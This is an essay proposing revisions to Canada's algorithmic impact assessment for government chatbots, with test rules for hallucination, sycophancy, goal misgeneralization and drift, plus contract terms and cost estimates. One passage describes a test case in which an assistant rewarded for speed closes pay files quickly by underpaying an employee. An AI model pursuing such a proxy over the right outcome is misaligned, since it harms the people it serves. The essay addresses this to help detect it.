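The benefits agency's staff tool fell from Level III to Level II because nobody had looked into the harm a wrong recommendation could do. Under the new rule, it would stay at Level III until that harm had been examined. But the rule also gives officials who don't know the impact a reason to guess low instead of saying they don't know. The form should therefore require a one-sentence justification, with a source, for any "little to no impact" answer.

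The second change concerns safeguards. The Secretariat's guidance asks departments to be prepared to provide documentary evidence "upon request", so a department can collect points for a promise. The new rule would be:

> You can claim points for a safeguard only if you attach a record that shows it working, such as an extract from the change log or test results, rather than a plan.

A team in the design phase has little to attach, so its score would include no deduction yet. The team could claim the points when it completes the form again before launch.

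The third change matters most.

> The system may go into service only after questions 2, 3 and 4 contain results for the version you plan to launch, the error rate is within your limit, and the peer reviewer has independently marked 30 of the answers. This requirement applies whatever the total score.

Without this rule, a department could leave all three tests blank, lose a few points and launch anyway. Governments sometimes need a tool quickly, so a deputy head might be allowed to waive the rule for 60 days, with the reason published on the day of the waiver.

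### A one-page form for chatbots and staff assistants

Many systems that give people false information make no administrative decision, so the full AIA may never reach them. A short form could.

A revised assessment would cover any product that writes text nobody at the agency has read, if the public or more than 50 employees can use it. The agency would state what the product is for, who uses it, about how many questions it answers each month, which model and version it uses, and who can change them. It would then ask the product 100 real questions and report how many answers were correct, false, misleadingly incomplete or declined, and who marked them. It would repeat 30 of the correctly answered questions, once worded neutrally and once with a mistaken belief included, and report how many answers became wrong in each case. The agency would also state what somebody could lose by acting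 on a wrong answer, how it would find out, and why the Directive on Automated Decision-Making does or does not apply to the product. Finally, it would record who will run the next test and when.

If the answer to the fifth question is money, legal status, health or liberty, the agency should move on to the six full questions. The benefits assistant would need the full questions because of the appeal deadline. AgPal Chat, the Canadian tool that helps farmers find grants, probably would too. A general office assistant such as VA GPT has no single purpose to test, but its agency could run the prompts that staff share most often on several records each.

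The sixth question would let outsiders tell an exempt system from one whose assessment is overdue. Vendors may also welcome it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked for documented decisions about when a new federal contract clause applies in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

A hundred questions would be enough to reveal false legal advice from a chatbot like New York's. If a chatbot gives false legal advice in 5% of its answers, a random hundred answers will include at least one false one more than 99% of the time. Thirty paired questions are much weaker evidence, because the true rate of sycophancy could be nearly 10% even if no answer changed.

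### The pay-backlog assistant on the revised form

Public Services and Procurement Canada published the points for every answer about its pay-backlog assistant, so anyone can rescore it. The example below keeps the form's old maximum of 126 raw points and assumes that the assistant uses a rented language model, as other government documents suggest. It also assumes that a "yes" to either question about the algorithm is worth four points, the highest score for any answer in the filing.

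| Answer | Published filing | Revised form | Change in raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the process difficult to explain? | No | Yes | +4 |
| Is the algorithm a trade secret? | No | Yes, or unknown | +4 |
| Effect on people's economic interests | Little to none | Moderate | +1 |
| Does the system analyse images and videos? | Yes | No, going by its description of the data | −4 |
| Raw score | 54 | 59 | +5 |
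| Safeguard points | 38 | 0 until the department attaches evidence | None |
| Current score | 46 | 59 | None |

The department earned the 15% deduction without planning any recourse process for employees who want to challenge a decision. It got three of its safeguard points for saying it would document and publish how it tests datasets for bias and other unexpected outcomes. Under the evidence rule, it would have to attach that document, and it would lose the deduction until it had attached enough others.

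The new score is 47% of the maximum, which is still Level II, so correcting the answers and tightening the rules would not change the tier. But if the assistant does read images, such as scanned letters, the score rises to 63, exactly half the maximum. One more point, perhaps for acknowledging that a pay error can last for months, would bring it to 51% and put the assistant in Level III. Whether the assistant reads scanned letters has little to do with whether it quotes the right salary, which is a good reason not to let the tier decide whether anyone tests the assistant.

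The new questions would change much more, because the filing has no answers to most of them. For question 2, the department could draw 300 acting cases that staff have already resolved and verified, then compare the salaries and dates the assistant gives with the final ones. For question 3, an adviser could write that an employee's acting pay ended in March when the file shows May.

Question 4 would take more thought. Speed is the obvious measure to test against. A tester could write two files that are identical except that one contains a letter extending the acting period by two months. Paying for only the original period is the quickest way to close either file, but it underpays the employee whose file contains the letter.

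| Duty | Published filing, Level II | Revised form, Level II |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the outputs | No minimum test or error rate | Results for questions 2, 3 and 4 before launch |
| Peer review | One expert reviews the system | The expert also marks 30 answers |
| Human involvement | Decisions allowed without direct human involvement | The same, after a full retest if the tool goes from advising to deciding |
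| Approval | None | A named official compares the results with limits set in advance |
| After launch | A log of changes to the model and system | The log, and a retest after each listed event |

The tool's move from artificial records to real cases would also have required a full set of new results.

### Who should run which test

Barrett and colleagues suggest that each organisation in the supply chain take on the risk work for which it has the best information, capability or opportunity. They write mainly for companies that build large models, but their principle is also a sensible way to divide this work.

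| Failure | Agency | Vendor | Central evaluation body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Tests the deployed system on its own questions | Supplies results for the model alone | Re-marks a random sample of the agency's answers |
| Sycophancy | Runs paired questions with its own instructions in place | Reports results for each version | Writes templates that agencies can adapt |
| Goal misgeneralization | Writes and runs cases where the measure and the right outcome conflict | Names what it rewarded in training | Examines widely used models with deeper access |
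| Drift | Repeats its question set after each listed event | Announces changes and keeps the old version available | Watches widely used models for unannounced changes |

Only the agency knows that a claimant can lose a disability payment by applying for another benefit, so it can't leave all the work to a central body. But 40 agencies that rent the same model don't each need to check it for unannounced updates. In Canada, the Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer could do the central work. It already oversees compliance with the directive, but it would need staff who can judge test results as well as forms. Barrett and colleagues also advise developers to keep track of important risks that nobody can measure yet. An agency following this advice would record a suspected wrong goal as an open problem when its tests are inconclusive.

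Much of the software needed for these tests already exists. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a free and open-source tool for evaluating language models. A tester supplies questions, reference answers and a grading method, and Inspect runs the questions, with repeats if needed, and logs every answer. An agency would need a programmer to connect it to a finished chatbot, and caseworkers would still have to write the questions.

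Testing software that an agency runs itself also has an advantage over a vendor's testing service, because the vendor can't shut it down. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard to close on 30 November 2026. Anthropic had chosen the same day to retire a version of Claude Sonnet. A customer that depended on both would have had to rebuild its tests while choosing a new model.

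Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supports this kind of record. The "Measure" part of its AI risk framework calls for documented test sets, metrics and tools, as El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI lists "confabulation", another word for hallucination, among the risks. The guidance is voluntary, and El Filali and Bedar note that the framework avoids prescribing how much evaluation is enough. The minimum numbers in questions 2, 3 and 4 are meant to fill that gap for government systems.

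### Contract terms that make testing possible

An agency can't test a new model before launch if the vendor switches to it without warning. Large buyers can write contract terms against this, as the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, has done. Its clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking is to follow.

GSA's AI contract clause covers chatbots, assistants, agents and office tools in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It also overrides conflicting terms of service. Unlike the White House testing rules, the clause doesn't depend on an agency deciding that a system is "high-impact", so it could cover the general chat tools that Veterans Affairs left out.

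Zava describes the terms that matter most for testing. Before replacing a model, a contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to let the agency use the successor alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The government may run its own automated tests on the system as deployed and configured for its users. When a contractor identifies a material change that makes the system less truthful or weakens its safeguards, the contractor has seven days to report the change. Will (2026) adds in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government can suspend use of a model at any time.

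The clause is weak because it requires only "reasonable efforts", not a guarantee, and the seven days start only when the contractor notices the change. A contractor that resells another company's model only has to pass on a retirement notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the replacement. The clause also doesn't specify what an agency must test during the 30 days, so an agency without a question set could let the period pass without testing.

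A government that wanted to support the six questions could use this clause:

> The supplier must identify the exact model version in service. It must give 60 days' notice before it replaces or retires a model, and must let the agency run the old and new versions in the deployed system for at least 30 of those days. It must tell the agency within seven days of finding that a change has made answers less accurate or more likely to agree with mistaken users. The agency may test the system at any time without revealing its questions, and may publish the results. The supplier must not train or tune a model on those questions. It must state what it rewarded when it trained or tuned the system.

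The 30-day and seven-day periods come from GSA, and the rest is new. Sixty days is realistic for a planned retirement, since Anthropic gave 61 days for the Claude model. A small city would struggle to impose these terms alone, but the Federation of American Scientists describes cooperative contracts, in which one state negotiates and others adopt the result. It warns that these contracts can lock many governments into the same bad terms. They could also spread a good clause quickly.

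### What the tests would cost

The estimates below cover the first year of two deployments. The small one is a staff assistant on the short form, and the large one is a public assistant that answers 10,000 questions a month and needs the full questions. The estimates are based on assumptions of four minutes to mark an answer, $60 for an hour of staff time, and four events in the year that each require a complete retest.

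| Work | Small deployment | Large deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Write and check reference answers | 100 at 6 minutes: 10 hours | 400 at 10 minutes: 67 hours |
| Write mistaken beliefs | 30 at 2 minutes: 1 hour | 200 at 3 minutes: 10 hours |
| Write pairs of case files | None | 100 pairs at 45 minutes: 75 hours |
| Mark the first test | 160 answers: 11 hours | 800 answers, 200 case outcomes and some second marking: 74 hours |
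| Set up and record | 8 hours | 80 hours |
| Four complete retests | 51 hours | 296 hours |
| Monthly checks and updates to reference answers | None | 203 hours |
| Total | About 80 hours, or $4,800 | About 805 hours, or $48,000 |

The large deployment would take about half of one employee's year and cost about 40 cents for each question the public asks. The Federation of American Scientists put the median value of more than 600 state AI contracts at about $1 million, and $48,000 is about 5% of that. The time needed to mark each answer is the least certain assumption. If staff had to read a long file and took eight minutes per answer, the total could rise by more than a third. The fees for running the model should be small by comparison.

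The retests would also fit within GSA's windows. A full retest of the large system takes about 74 hours, so two people could finish it in a week.

### Objections

Eighty hours is still a lot for an office of five people. PSC (2026), an association of US government contractors, urged GSA to phase in its clause and reduce the compliance burden, and small agencies could fairly ask for the same. El Filali and Bedar argue that small, imperfect tests are useful early on because the faults are large and changes have large effects. If a system gets 10% of its answers wrong, 20 random questions have an 88% chance of revealing at least one error. An office could therefore start with 20 questions in the first week and build up to 100 by launch. An office without the staff to mark 100 answers probably also lacks the staff to deal with the system's errors.

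An agency team that wants to launch a system may choose easy questions, tune the system to them or repeat the test until it passes. If the limit is 4% and the true error rate is 5%, the system would pass a 300-question test by luck about one time in four. A team that tried five times with fresh questions would have roughly a three-in-four chance of passing at least once. Question 2 therefore covers failed tests as well. The central body should also receive the question set and the limits before the first test, and keep some questions of its own that the agency has never seen.

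Secret test questions can be unfair to vendors. GSA's March draft would have let the government run tests without disclosing its methods (Subject to Inquiry, *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements*, 2026). The final clause allows assessments for "unsolicited ideological content", among other things. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the phrase could mean different things to different people (Will, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, 2026). The remedy is to publish the marking guide and keep only the questions secret, so that vendors can dispute the standard but can't train their models on the test.

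Another worry, that official benchmarks would measure the wrong thing, is justified if agencies buy a general test and report its score. El Filali and Bedar give the example of ROUGE, a common measure that counts the words an answer shares with a reference text. "You have 60 days to appeal" shares five of its six words with the correct "You have 30 days to appeal", so it would score well even though a claimant who relied on it could miss her deadline. Questions drawn from an agency's own users, with answers marked by people who know the rules, avoid most of this problem, and the large deployment's monthly sample would pick up new kinds of question.

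Vendors will say that some answers are trade secrets. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes how GSA added a trade-secret exemption to the documentation duties in its June draft. This is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because nobody needs a model's weights or training data to ask it about an appeal deadline. Question 4 is the exception, since a vendor may not want to reveal what it rewarded. An agency could accept a general answer, such as "user ratings and completed tasks", and test against that. If the vendor refuses to answer, the agency can still test the measures that seem most likely, but it should note the refusal in the published form.

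The most serious objection is that a government should drop the questionnaire and require tests instead. For the four failures, requiring tests would provide most of the benefit, and a government willing to make only one of these changes should adopt the rule that blocks launch. But the American rules already require testing for high-impact systems without setting a minimum sample or an acceptable error rate, and a very limited test can satisfy a requirement like that.

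Testers also need to know what to look for. El Filali and Bedar describe risk assessment as identifying possible harms and deciding what is acceptable, and evaluation as checking whether failures occur and how often. A questionnaire is reasonable for risk assessment because it draws on officials who know the rules and the people affected. Canada could replace quite a few of the 106 questions in its questionnaire with six that someone has to answer by using the system.
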